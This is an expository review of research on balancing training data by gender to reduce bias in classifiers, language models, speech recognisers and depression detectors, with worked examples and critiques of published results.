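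They also fine-tuned Mistral on 100 captions in two versions each, one about a man and one about a woman, with the same emotions for both. Afterwards, the model showed no significant difference between women and men for any of the 26 emotions. This is weak evidence about how well balancing works, because the original model had shown a significant difference for only one emotion, pleasure.

In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two models predicted the gender of members of the European Parliament. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples split fairly evenly between women and men did not help the models identify women. The larger model's F1 score fell from 44.9 to 32.1 for women and rose from 72.8 to 75.3 for men. The smaller model's score for women also fell substantially.

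Gender is the label in this task, so the reasoning about $\lambda(g)$ does not apply. There was also no comparison with a model fine-tuned on unbalanced examples, which might have done even worse. Still, the result shows that a model can become less accurate for women after training on roughly balanced data.

The gender totals in a training set also do not always predict what a model learns from it. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* examined OLMo 3, a family of language models with public training data. The researchers prompted the models to write stories about a person with a given occupation and education, and recorded the person's gender when the prompt did not specify one. Each stage of training after pre-training made the models more likely to write about a woman. By the end, the share of women in the stories was higher than in US employment figures,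 except in heavily male-dominated occupations.

The data for the first of those stages, supervised fine-tuning, contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and the researchers consider this surplus too small to explain the shift. Equalising those totals, a form of overall balancing, would not control which occupations the female words appear with. The later stages of training, which rely on preferences and rewards, also increased the tendency further.

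## What balancing leaves in the model, and why

Down-sampling removes some biographies from the training data, but the remaining ones still contain "she", "husband" and other clues to gender. These clues are less useful for predicting occupation in the balanced data, but the model's encoder may still represent them, and a later change to the model could make its predictions depend on them again.

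### Reading gender from the encoder

Researchers test whether an encoder's output contains information about gender by freezing the encoder and training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from that output. Orgad and colleagues ran a linear probe on their gender-balanced test data. Every occupation in that data has as many women as men, so the probe could not succeed by recognising the occupation and guessing its usual gender.

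A probe's accuracy can be misleading, for instance if the probe memorises its examples. Orgad and colleagues therefore also measured how quickly it learned. They trained it on 2% of the biographies and had it predict gender in the next portion, then trained it on 3%, and so on in steps up to the full set. The better the predictions, the fewer bits it takes to record everyone's true gender. With two genders and no information, that takes one bit per person, so for $n$ people

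$$\text{Compression} = \frac{n}{n_1 - \sum_{i} \log_2 p_i(g_{i+1} \mid h_{i+1})}.$$

Here $n_1$ is the size of the first portion. The probe trained on the first $i$ portions assigns probability $p_i$ to the true genders $g_{i+1}$ in the next portion, given the encoder's output $h_{i+1}$. A score of 1 means the output doesn't help the probe predict gender, and higher scores mean gender is easier to predict from the output.

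| Encoder | Compression | Bits per biography |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa before fine-tuning | 10.12 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on oversampled data | 8.52 | 0.12 |
| RoBERTa with random values, never trained | 5.61 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on the original data | 4.12 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned on down-sampled data | 3.57 | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuned on scrubbed data | 1.70 | 0.59 |

Down-sampling lowered the score from 4.12 to 3.57, a change that was not statistically significant. Gender was still almost as easy to extract from the model as after ordinary fine-tuning.

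Gender is easier to read from the untrained network, which has learned nothing about nurses or surgeons, than from either of those fine-tuned models. Pronouns in a text leave a trace in almost any numbers that a network computes from it. A high score therefore shows that gender information is present, but does not show that the model has learned a stereotype.

Probes can also pick up features other than the one being tested. According to *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), ordinary probes for the grammatical gender of nouns relied partly on the surrounding context, so they overestimated how well gender itself could be predicted. A probe on biographies may likewise respond to topics that are more common in women's biographies. This matters less for fairness, because those topics can cause a gap just as a pronoun can.

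### Retraining the classification layer

Orgad and colleagues then tested whether the remaining gender information could cause bias again. They froze the fine-tuned encoders and trained new classification layers on the original, unbalanced data. The table uses the detailed results in their appendix.

| Measure | Down-sampled model | Same encoder, new layer | Never balanced, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|
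| Accuracy | 86.1% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| TPR gap, gap-share correlation | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| TPR gap, sum | 1.60 | 2.16 | 2.48 |
| FPR gap, sum | 0.030 | 0.081 | 0.073 |
| Separation | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Sufficiency | 1.22 | 8.37 | 9.70 |

Most of the improvement disappeared after retraining. The gap-share correlation moved more than four fifths of the way back to its level in the model that was never balanced, and the summed TPR gap nearly two thirds. The paper's main table gives 1.32 for sufficiency after retraining, which would mean hardly any of that bias returned. The appendix gives 8.37, which fits the other measures much better, so 1.32 is probably a mistake.

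A short piece of mathematics explains why the encoder matters here. Let $S$ be the set of encoder outputs that a classification layer labels "surgeon". The layer's TPR gap for surgeons is the difference between the shares of female and male surgeons whose outputs fall in $S$. That difference cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest such difference over all possible sets:

$$|\mathrm{Gap}_y| \le \mathrm{TV}_y = \sup_S \big|P(h \in S \mid F, y) - P(h \in S \mid M, y)\big|.$$

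Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, use this distance to put an upper limit on how much the mix of groups in the fine-tuning data can matter when only the last layer is trained. If women and men in the same occupation have nearly the same distribution of encoder outputs, no last layer can treat them very differently.

The probe's accuracy roughly indicates how far Orgad's encoders are from that. With equal numbers of women and men, the best possible probe has an accuracy of $(1+\mathrm{TV}_y)/2$. A probe on unscrubbed biographies was right 90.7% of the time, so $\mathrm{TV}_y$ must average at least 0.81 across people's occupations. In principle, a layer could then produce gaps of 81 percentage points, about ten times the average gap in the unbalanced model. The size of the actual gaps depends largely on the data used to train the layer.

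### Whether the improvement is superficial

Orgad and colleagues conclude that down-sampling was mostly "cosmetic" because the encoder stayed biased. But someone who deploys the down-sampled model also deploys its balanced classification layer. The bias returned only after the researchers trained a new classification layer on data in which gender predicts occupation, which amounts to undoing the balancing.

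Their own results support this objection. Across the fine-tuned models, differences in compression explained only 5% of the variation in the summed TPR gap before retraining, but 45% afterwards. With DeBERTa, another language model, the share rose from zero to 20%. Compression is therefore a poor guide to the gaps in the model as trained, though it better predicts the gaps that could return. The lowest gap-share correlation in the study, 0.16, came from a balanced layer on top of the pre-trained encoder, even though gender was easiest to read from that encoder.

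"Superficial" therefore fairly describes the change to the encoder but not to the whole classifier, whose errors became more equal. The distinction matters when someone reuses the encoder for another task, as Orgad and colleagues warn, or updates the classifier with new, unbalanced biographies. Even then, a little of the benefit may survive. After retraining, the summed TPR gap was still 13% smaller than in the model that was never balanced, although the summed FPR gap was slightly larger.

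Other methods can have longer-lasting effects. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) describes two that are applied during pre-training: gender-swapping augmentation and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network as it learns. Their benefits carried over to fine-tuning, and the models were less prone to relearn associations with gender. These results support intervening before fine-tuning, but they aren't evidence that down-sampling works.

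### Leakage from balanced photographs

A model's outputs can also reveal gender when the labels in its training data do not. Wang and colleagues studied this in two photograph datasets, COCO and imSitu. They trained a classifier, which they call an attacker, to predict the gender of the person in a photograph without access to the photograph. Dataset leakage, $\lambda_D$, is the attacker's accuracy when it is given only the true labels, such as the objects present. Model leakage, $\lambda_M$, is its accuracy when it is given the outputs of a model that predicts those labels. The attackers were trained and tested on equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

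A model makes mistakes, and random mistakes blur the link between objects and gender. For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues randomly changed true labels until they were only as accurate as the model, at some level $a$ of the F1 score. They define bias amplification as

$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a).$$

A positive value means that the model's outputs reveal more about gender than labels with the same number of random errors would. These are the results for COCO as they tightened the cap on the ratio of men to women for each object:

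| Cap on the ratio | Dataset leakage | Same, with random errors | Model leakage | Amplification | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 | 58.2 |
| 3 | 62.0% | 57.5% | 67.8% | 10.3 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 56.8% | 54.7% | 64.5% | 9.7 | 56.2 |
| 1 | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 48.2 |

Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels but much less from the model outputs. The contrast was sharper on imSitu, where dataset leakage fell from 68.3% to 54.0% but model leakage fell only from 76.9% to 74.8%, and amplification rose slightly, from 20.5 to 21.6.

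After balancing, model leakage above the 50% that guessing would achieve fell by about a third on COCO and by less than a tenth on imSitu. Wang and colleagues write that models amplify gender bias as much as if the data had not been balanced. That is true of the difference $\Delta$, but $\Delta$ doesn't show the improvement on COCO.

The comparison between labels and outputs is also uneven. The attacker for dataset leakage received only whether each object was present, while the attacker for model leakage received a numerical score for every object. Scores contain more information than yes-or-no answers, so some of the ten points could come from the format. Testing the attacker on the model's yes-or-no answers would show how much.

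Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, also object that the difference has no direction, so it cannot separate the influence of gender on predicted objects from the influence of objects on predicted gender. They add that it treats a rise in bias from 0 to 0.05 the same as one from 0.90 to 0.95, although in the first case the model has introduced a bias that its data did not have. By that standard, the result for balanced COCO data is more worrying than the constant ten-point difference suggests. They also find such measures sensitive to the choice of attacker, but that seems a smaller problem here, since model leakage on the original COCO data ranged from 68.5% to 71.0% across seven versions of the attacker.

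Mean average precision, a score for how well the model finds each object without false alarms, dropped by ten points at the strictest cap. That cap removed nearly three quarters of the images, and there was no unbalanced control set of the same size, so the loss may come mostly from having less data. The balance was also not quite exact, because the best set Wang and colleagues could find still had ratios of up to 1.08. When Tokas and colleagues required exact equality on COCO, they could keep only 12 of its objects.

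### Unlabelled proxies

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on features that nobody has labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men cooking, and children often appear in the cooking scenes. A model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the dataset, the model will predict "cooking" too often for women. A researcher cannot balance for children without knowing which photographs contain them.

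The same thing can happen in text. Take 400 invented biographies after joint balancing, with 100 people in each combination of gender and occupation, and count how many mention work with children:

| | Mention children | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 60 | 40 |
| Male nurses | 30 | 70 |
| Female surgeons | 30 | 70 |
| Male surgeons | 10 | 90 |

Nurses make up 90 of the 130 people who mention children, so this feature helps predict occupation. A model that used nothing else would label those 130 people as nurses and everyone else as surgeons. It would correctly label 90% of the male surgeons but only 70% of the female ones, and 60% of the female nurses but only 30% of the male ones. An attacker could guess gender correctly for 62.5% of people from these predictions, compared with 50% from the true occupations. The model's errors follow the stereotype even though each combination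 of gender and occupation has the same number of people and the model never uses gender.

Most nurses in the original data are women, so the name of a women's college is a clue that someone is a nurse. If female nurses and female surgeons attended women's colleges equally often, the name is no longer a clue once the genders are balanced within each occupation. Balancing can therefore neutralise a proxy that is connected only to gender, but not one that also helps predict occupation among people of the same gender.

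Real biographies contain proxies of both kinds. Orgad and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess gender from scrubbed biographies, then repeatedly deleted the most predictive words and trained it again. Among nurses, "husband" and "midwife" predicted that the person was a woman, while "emergency", "forces" and "mental" predicted a man. "Midwife" and "emergency" describe specialties, so deleting them would remove information about people's work.

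### Conditions for success

Schrouff and colleagues state more generally when balancing works. Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the label and $G$ for gender or another attribute that should not influence predictions. Their jointly balanced distribution, in which label and attribute are independent, is

$$Q(X,Y,G) = P(X \mid Y,G)\,P(Y)\,P(G).$$

Balancing leaves the first factor unchanged. In the example, it changes how many female surgeons there are relative to other groups, but not what their biographies are like.

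They divide the input into three parts, according to which causal paths connect it to the label and the attribute:

| Part | Connected to | Possible example in a biography |
|---|---|---|
| $X_Y$ | The label only | A surgical technique |
| $X_G$ | The attribute only | A women's college |
| $X_{YG}$ | Both | Work with children |

The aim is a model that uses only $X_Y$. Such a model should be risk-invariant, which means that its average error stays the same however strongly label and attribute are correlated where people use it. It should also be optimal, meaning that no other model has a lower average error. Schrouff and colleagues prove that the best model for the balanced data has both properties if

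$$X_Y \perp_Q G \mid Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[Y \mid X] = \mathbb{E}_Q[Y \mid X_Y].$$

The first condition is that, among people with the same occupation, the occupation-related content has the same distribution for women and men. The second is that nothing else in the text helps predict the occupation once that content is known. Mentions of a women's college meet the second condition if they are equally common among women in both occupations. Mentions of work with children don't meet it, because they still help predict the occupation.

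These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may still help when they do not hold. They also describe the best possible model, which a trained model may not match. The trained model's final layer must be able to ignore the attribute in the encoder's output, and balancing alone cannot guarantee this.

### Four causal structures

Schrouff and colleagues illustrate this with four tasks, three using handwritten digits and one using Amazon reviews. In all of them the unwanted attribute is artificial, not gender. The table compares each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on test data in which label and attribute are unrelated. The last column shows how often a probe correctly identified the attribute from the model, where 50% is chance.

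| Task and training data | Accuracy, own mix | Accuracy, unrelated | Worst-group accuracy, unrelated | Attribute readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% | 99.6% |
| Coloured digits, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 48.6% |
| Reviews, only labels balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% | 69.0% |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% | 54.5% |
| Digits with a second cue, balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% | 66.5% |
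| Digits with a mixed cue, balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 88.1% |

The paper's formula for worst-group accuracy divides the data by attribute alone, but the figures must refer to combinations of label and attribute, because two equally large groups could not average 67.2% if one of them scored zero.

**Coloured digits.** The model has to tell whether a digit is below five. The top of each image contains red or blue noise, and a hidden common cause $U$ links the colour to the label:

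$$Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow G, \qquad Y \rightarrow X_Y, \qquad G \rightarrow X_G.$$

The colour gives no information about the digit's shape, so both conditions hold. After balancing, the probe can no longer detect the colour in the model at all, unlike gender in RoBERTa. This may be because the small network was trained only on the balanced images, whereas RoBERTa had been trained on a large amount of text before any balancing.

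**Amazon reviews.** The model predicts whether readers found a review helpful. Schrouff and colleagues added one of two meaningless endings to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxx" or "theyyyy", and made the choice of ending correlate with helpfulness. Here the content of the review influences the label, instead of the other way round:

$$X_Y \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow G, \qquad G \rightarrow X_G.$$

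Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9%. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 57.4%, but those two figures come from different test sets, each with the same mix as the model's training data. The unbalanced model could therefore still use the endings in its test set to predict helpfulness. When the endings were unrelated to helpfulness, the balanced model was slightly more accurate (58.3% compared with 55.8%). Schrouff and colleagues conclude that balancing made the model risk-invariant but not optimal.

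The third task adds a second cue, a green cross on the left or right of each digit. The position of the cross is also correlated with the label, through other hidden causes. Balancing the colours leaves most of this correlation in place, and the model relies on the cross. Because the cross is also correlated with the colour, some unfairness between colours remains. The children in the cooking photographs could be a second cue of this kind.

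In the last task, the image is red only if the label and the attribute are both 0, and blue otherwise. After balancing, every red image has label 0, and two thirds of blue images have label 1. The best model that saw only the colour would therefore give label 1 an average probability of 2/3 when the attribute is 1 and 1/3 when it is 0, even though the labels would be evenly split in both groups. On the test set, where the colour depended only on the attribute, the trained model misclassified every image with one combination of label and colour, probably label 1 with red, which never occurred in training.

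Predicting occupations is more like the digit tasks than the review tasks, because a person's job shapes their biography. Biographies also contain mixed cues such as "midwife", and no one can list all the others. That would explain why down-sampling narrows gender gaps without closing them, but nobody has checked this by mapping the causal structure of Bias in Bios.

Schrouff and colleagues also tested perceived gender, using a model trained to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. On the same balanced test data, training on a balanced subset raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67% and overall accuracy from 79% to 84%. A probe could still correctly predict gender from the model 71% of the time, down from 87%. Pre-training on other photographs improved accuracy but did not clearly reduce the remaining unfairness. After further tests, Schrouff and colleagues suspect that another,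 unidentified feature is involved, though the test set had only 400 photographs.

### Balancing does not delete a causal link

The balanced coloured digits can be thought of as data from a world in which the unwanted link never existed, but the balanced reviews cannot, because removing examples from them creates a new correlation.

The table covers 400 invented reviews, 100 for each combination of content and word ending. It shows how many are helpful and unhelpful before and after joint balancing, which leaves 70 reviews for each combination of label and ending. The balanced counts are rounded expected values.

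| Ending | Content | Original (helpful / unhelpful) | Balanced (helpful / unhelpful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xxxx | Detailed | 90 / 10 | 48 / 10 |
| xxxx | Brief | 40 / 60 | 22 / 60 |
| yyyy | Detailed | 60 / 40 | 60 / 22 |
| yyyy | Brief | 10 / 90 | 10 / 48 |

Before balancing, half the reviews with each ending are detailed. There are too many helpful reviews ending in "xxxx", so down-sampling removes some of them, mostly detailed ones. It also removes unhelpful reviews ending in "yyyy", most of which are brief. Afterwards, 42% of the "xxxx" reviews are detailed, compared with 58% of the "yyyy" reviews. Balancing therefore creates a correlation between content and ending, which were previously independent.

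The ending also remains useful to the model. Among detailed reviews in the balanced data, 83% of those with "xxxx" are helpful, compared with 74% of those with "yyyy". Balancing has cut the difference from 30 points to 9. If the endings had been assigned at random, 75% of detailed reviews would have been helpful with either one.

This matters when researchers combine balancing with other remedies, such as penalising a model during training if its predictions depend on the attribute. In the original reviews, content is independent of the ending, so the model can use it without being penalised. Balancing makes detail correlate with the ending, so the penalty then discourages the use of content too. In the Amazon experiment, models trained with the penalty were less accurate on balanced data than on the original data at similar penalty strengths.

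### Several attributes at once

If an unlabelled feature causes the trouble, developers can label and balance it too, but balancing one variable can unbalance another. Suppose a dataset has 250 nurses, all women, and 750 surgeons, of whom 250 are women, so that half the people are women. Cutting the surgeons to 250 at random makes the occupations equal but leaves about 83 female surgeons, so women now make up 67% of the data. Schrouff and colleagues give the general rule for when this happens.

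Balancing each variable separately can also miss their combinations. Consider news articles tagged with politics, family, both or neither, and suppose there are 100 of each kind:

| Tags | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and family | 80 | 20 |
| Politics only | 20 | 80 |
| Family only | 20 | 80 |
| Neither | 80 | 20 |

Half the politics articles and half the family articles are about women, so balancing gender within each label would remove no articles. But an article with both labels is four times as likely to be about a woman as about a man, and a model can learn that association.

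In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023) produced this effect by adding white pixels in three corners of digit images. Each pixel was equally common in two groups of digits, but two of the pixel pairs occurred with one group 80% of the time. In the trained models' predictions, these shares rose to 92% and 99%. Measures based on one pixel at a time showed no amplification.

They also worked with COCO, repeating images until each object was within 2.5 percentage points of an even gender split. For single objects, the share of one gender in the model's predictions differed from its share in the training data by 5.5 points on average. When they included combinations of objects, the average was 21.9 points. That figure probably overstates the problem, because it uses absolute differences and includes combinations that may occur only once with a given gender, whose shares can change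 greatly by chance alone.

Zhao and colleagues consider it infeasible to balance every combination, and the counts in Bias in Bios support this view. Balancing jointly by occupation and gender leaves only 88 people per cell, because the training data has only 88 female rappers. If researchers added an attribute that 10% of the people in every cell have, the smallest cell would have about nine people, and balancing across all 112 cells would keep about 1,000 biographies. A second such attribute would leave about one person in the smallest of 224 cells, so balancing would keep only about 224 of the 257,000 biographies.

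Researchers therefore have to choose which attributes to balance. Alloula and colleagues suggest measuring how far apart the groups are in the pre-trained encoder. They fine-tuned models for handwritten digits, medical images and online comments, varying a given group's share of the data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

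Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor the original model's performance on that group reliably predicted these differences. Groups that were further apart in the encoder tended to be more sensitive to their share of the data. A researcher could use this to avoid discarding text to balance an attribute that hardly matters. However, the experiments varied each group's overall share, so they are a better guide to overall balancing than to breaking the link between an attribute and particular labels.

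## Balancing the gender of writers and speakers

Sometimes the gender being balanced is that of the writer or speaker. The harm is then a higher error rate for one group, as when a speech recogniser makes more mistakes on women's speech than on men's. This can happen even if gender is not correlated with the label, so the usual aim is overall balancing. Down-sampling can make the totals equal, but it adds no examples from the group that has too few.

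### How a group's error depends on the counts

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) model the error for group $g$ as a sum of three terms:

$$\mathrm{Error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the total from all groups. The first term covers what a model can learn only from the group's own examples, such as its typical vocabulary or pitch. The second covers what it can learn from any group's examples. The last term, $\delta_g$, is a floor that more data of the same kind will not lower.

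Suppose that a company has 9,000 texts by men and 1,000 by women, and that for both genders $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\tau^2 = 2$, $p = q = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Training texts (men / women) | Error, men | Error, women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 8.1% | 10.2% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 / 1,000, after down-sampling | 12.6% | 12.6% | 0 |
| 5,000 / 5,000, after collecting more from women | 8.4% | 8.4% | 0 |

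Down-sampling closes the gap, but the error rises by more than half for men and by about a quarter for women. The model has 1,000 texts by women either way, so only the shared term changes for them. If the total falls from $n$ to $n'$, their error changes by

$$\tau_g^2\left(n'^{-q} - n^{-q}\right) \ge 0.$$

Removing men's texts can at best leave the error on women's texts unchanged, which happens when the model learns nothing about women's texts from men's. Replacing 4,000 of the men's texts with new ones by women also closes the gap, and it lowers the error on women's texts while raising the error on men's only slightly.

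This need not contradict the experiments in which discarding data helped the worst-served group, because in those the model was learning a shortcut from some of the discarded examples. The scaling law leaves out such harm because it assumes that extra data never hurts. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in images of skin lesions. One study had supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed harmless lesions. When those images were removed, the model's AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

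They also fitted the law to book reviews, using the star rating as the label and the genre, history or fantasy, as the group. In the fitted curves, doubling the total number of reviews shrinks the shared term by 23% or 24%, while doubling one genre's own reviews shrinks its own term by only 5% for history and 1% for fantasy. For text like this, discarding reviews from one group would make the model worse for both. The exact values are unreliable, because quite different ones can fit the same data.

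Even when the total is fixed, equal counts are not always best. If $\gamma_g$ is a group's share of the people who will use the system, the law gives the lowest average error when the group's share of the training data is

$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}.$$

With the numbers above, if 10% of users are women, the best share of texts by women is 19%, well above their share of users but far below half. If half the users are women but $\sigma^2$ is twice as large for them as for men, the best share is 61%.

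A developer who cares most about the worse-served group would instead choose the mix that minimises the higher of the two groups' errors. Rolf and colleagues estimated this mix for new training sets by fitting the law to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews per genre. For a set of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre was between 0.02% and 4% in ten trials. These unbalanced sets had a lower worst-genre error on average than sets with equal counts. But for a set of 40,000, the recommended share ranged from 0.002% to 82%, so a small pilot is a poor guide to the best mix for a much larger set.

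### Levelling down

Levelling down occurs when a gap closes because results get worse for the better-served group. The gap alone doesn't show whether this has happened, because the down-sampled set and the newly collected one in the example both have a gap of zero. A report therefore has to give each group's error alongside the gap.

Levelling down, which makes a model less accurate for men without making it more accurate for women, helps women only in some uses. If men and women compete for places on a shortlist, a classifier that recognises men's qualifications more often puts women at a disadvantage, and removing that gap helps women even if the classifier's error rate for them stays the same. Users of speech recognition don't compete in this way, so women gain nothing when the system makes more errors on men's speech.

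*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) comes close to a pure case of balancing writers by gender. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish 1,400 Twitter users who had disclosed a depression diagnosis from 1,400 who had not. They used a separate model to predict each user's gender and race from their tweets, then resampled the users either to match US depression rates or to make four groups equal in size. The table gives F1 scores and two average differences between groups.

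| | All data | Matched to US rates | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Equalized-odds difference | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Equal-opportunity difference | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Training on equal-sized groups gave the smallest differences between groups, which Aguirre and colleagues call a considerable improvement. However, performance fell by 0.09 to 0.15 for three of the groups, and the 0.03 gain for men of colour was within the margin of error. The set matched to US rates performed better than the equal one for every group, including the worst-served, so the equal set is preferable only if the differences between groups are the sole criterion.

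Another of their experiments suggests why removing users hurt performance so much. On a smaller dataset of 950 users, they added equal numbers of users from each group to the training set until a group ran out, then continued with the others. Performance for the small groups kept improving after all their members had been added, so the other groups' tweets were helping too.

Balancing had less clear-cut results for depression detection from interviews. Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, used 107 recorded interviews in which 39% of the women but only 22% of the men were depressed, so gender was also correlated with the label. They balanced the data by both gender and diagnosis, which left 14 interviews for each combination. With a model that used spectrograms (pictures of the pitches in a sound), F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.57 for women and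 from 0.53 to 0.51 for men, narrowing the gap from 14 points to 6.

Bailey and Plumbley suggest that the score fell because the model had been using gender as a clue, which fits the especially large drop for depressed women. Lost data is probably not the main reason, since the unbalanced models already trained on equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people, about 62 interviews in all, compared with 56 after balancing. When they gave a similar model raw audio, F1 after balancing fell from 0.68 to 0.59 for women but rose from 0.55 to 0.67 for men, so it then scored higher for men. The validation set had only five depressed men, so one of them could change the share recognised by 20 percentage points.

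Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, also used these interviews, with a slightly larger training set of 142. Joint balancing cut it to 76. They report fairer and more accurate results from a method that keeps all 142 and subtracts the part of each prediction that comes from gender alone. This result is encouraging but far from settled, because the test set had only 14 depressed people.

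### Speech recognition with different shares of women

In *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021) varied the gender mix of audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech without changing the amount of data. They trained speech recognisers from scratch, each on 3,816 books, of which women had read 30%, 50% or 70%. They also trained recognisers on two smaller sets of 2,671 books each, one read only by men and the other only by women. The test set had 87 books and 40 readers, none of whom appeared in the training data.

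The score is the word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Training data | WER, women | WER, men |
|---|---|---|
| Men only (fewer books) | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| 30% women | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| 50% women | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| 50% women, second selection | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| 50% women, third selection | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| 70% women | 9.6% | 8.3% |
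| Women only (fewer books) | 10.9% | 12.7% |

Leaving out one gender entirely clearly hurt accuracy, but varying the share of women between 30% and 70% mattered much less. Men's WER was the same at 30% and 70% women, although the number of books read by men fell from 2,671 to 1,145. The gap between men's and women's WER narrowed from 2.6 points to 1.3. It was statistically significant at 30% women and in only the second of the three balanced sets, but not at 70%.

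The three balanced sets in the table differ only in which readers the random draw picked, yet women's WER ranges from 8.3% to 11.0%, a wider gap than the one between the 30% and 70% sets. Garnerin and colleagues conclude that the individuals in the training data matter more than the gender balance, except at the extremes. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (2019), linked women's scarcity in broadcast recordings to worse recognition of their speech. In broadcasts, though, gender can correlate with a speaker's role, and professional presenters may be easier to transcribe.

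The gender mix matters even less when the starting model has had much more prior training. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on 11 sets of 2,671 LibriSpeech recordings, ranging from all men to all women. Before fine-tuning, WER was 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men. Fine-tuning on men alone lowered it to 8.5% for women and 8.4% for men, the smallest gap among the 11 sets. So training on recordings of men can improve recognition of women's speech, at least for audiobook readings.

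ElGhazaly and colleagues write that including more women in the data generally improved recognition of women, and that 60% to 70% women is the best compromise. Their figures support neither claim well. Across the 11 sets, the correlation between the share of women and women's WER is only 0.07. Overall WER rose from 7.6% at 70% women to 9.9% at 80%, too large a jump to be a plausible effect of gender. The 70% set probably had a lucky selection of recordings.

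Balancing a training set while keeping its size fixed sometimes improves both accuracy and measured bias. In *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), deepfake detectors trained on 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos were more accurate and had smaller gaps between groups when the people in the videos were demographically balanced. The unbalanced set was 65.3% male, but it was also uneven in race and age, so gender may have contributed little. Alloula and colleagues found that balancing by gender had little effect when they fine-tuned two large radiology models, but balancing by type of image raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

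### Why equal counts can leave unequal errors

**One group's language may be harder to classify.** Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, trained classifiers to predict the star ratings of British hotel and restaurant reviews. Each training set had 1,000 to 8,000 reviews, with equal numbers for each rating, written by women, by men or half by each. Training on 4,000 reviews of three-star hotels, half by each gender, produced predictions that correlated with the true ratings at about 0.78 for women's reviews and 0.76 for men's. Women's reviews were easier to classify with nearly every training set, including those with only men's reviews.

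Training on one gender usually gave slightly better results for that gender when the number of reviews was fixed. But 2,000 mixed reviews always gave better results than 1,000 from the matching gender, so reviews by the other gender were worth keeping. In a companion study, *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (2018), Thelwall used lists of sentiment words and again found men's opinions harder to detect, because men express them less explicitly, which balancing the training data does not change.

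The depression classifiers had a similar problem. Such classifiers rely on first-person pronouns as a clue because depressed people tend to use more of them. Aguirre and colleagues found no such difference among men of colour in either of their datasets. Even with equal numbers of users from each group, error stayed higher for people of colour.

Whether speech recognition makes more errors for men or for women varies between studies and languages. Men had the higher word error rate (WER) in every system that *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) tested. In *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), a study of medical conversations in Indian languages, the best system had a WER of 56.2% for women and 46.5% for men in Hindi, but men fared slightly worse over all three languages. Developers therefore have to measure errors by gender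 before deciding whose recordings to add.

**One group's labels may be noisier.** *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested emotion classifiers on 1.7 million posts whose writers had tagged their own mood. Every type of classifier, including large language models, had a higher error rate on men's posts. This was also true of fixed dictionaries of emotional words, where a shortage of training texts by men cannot be the cause.

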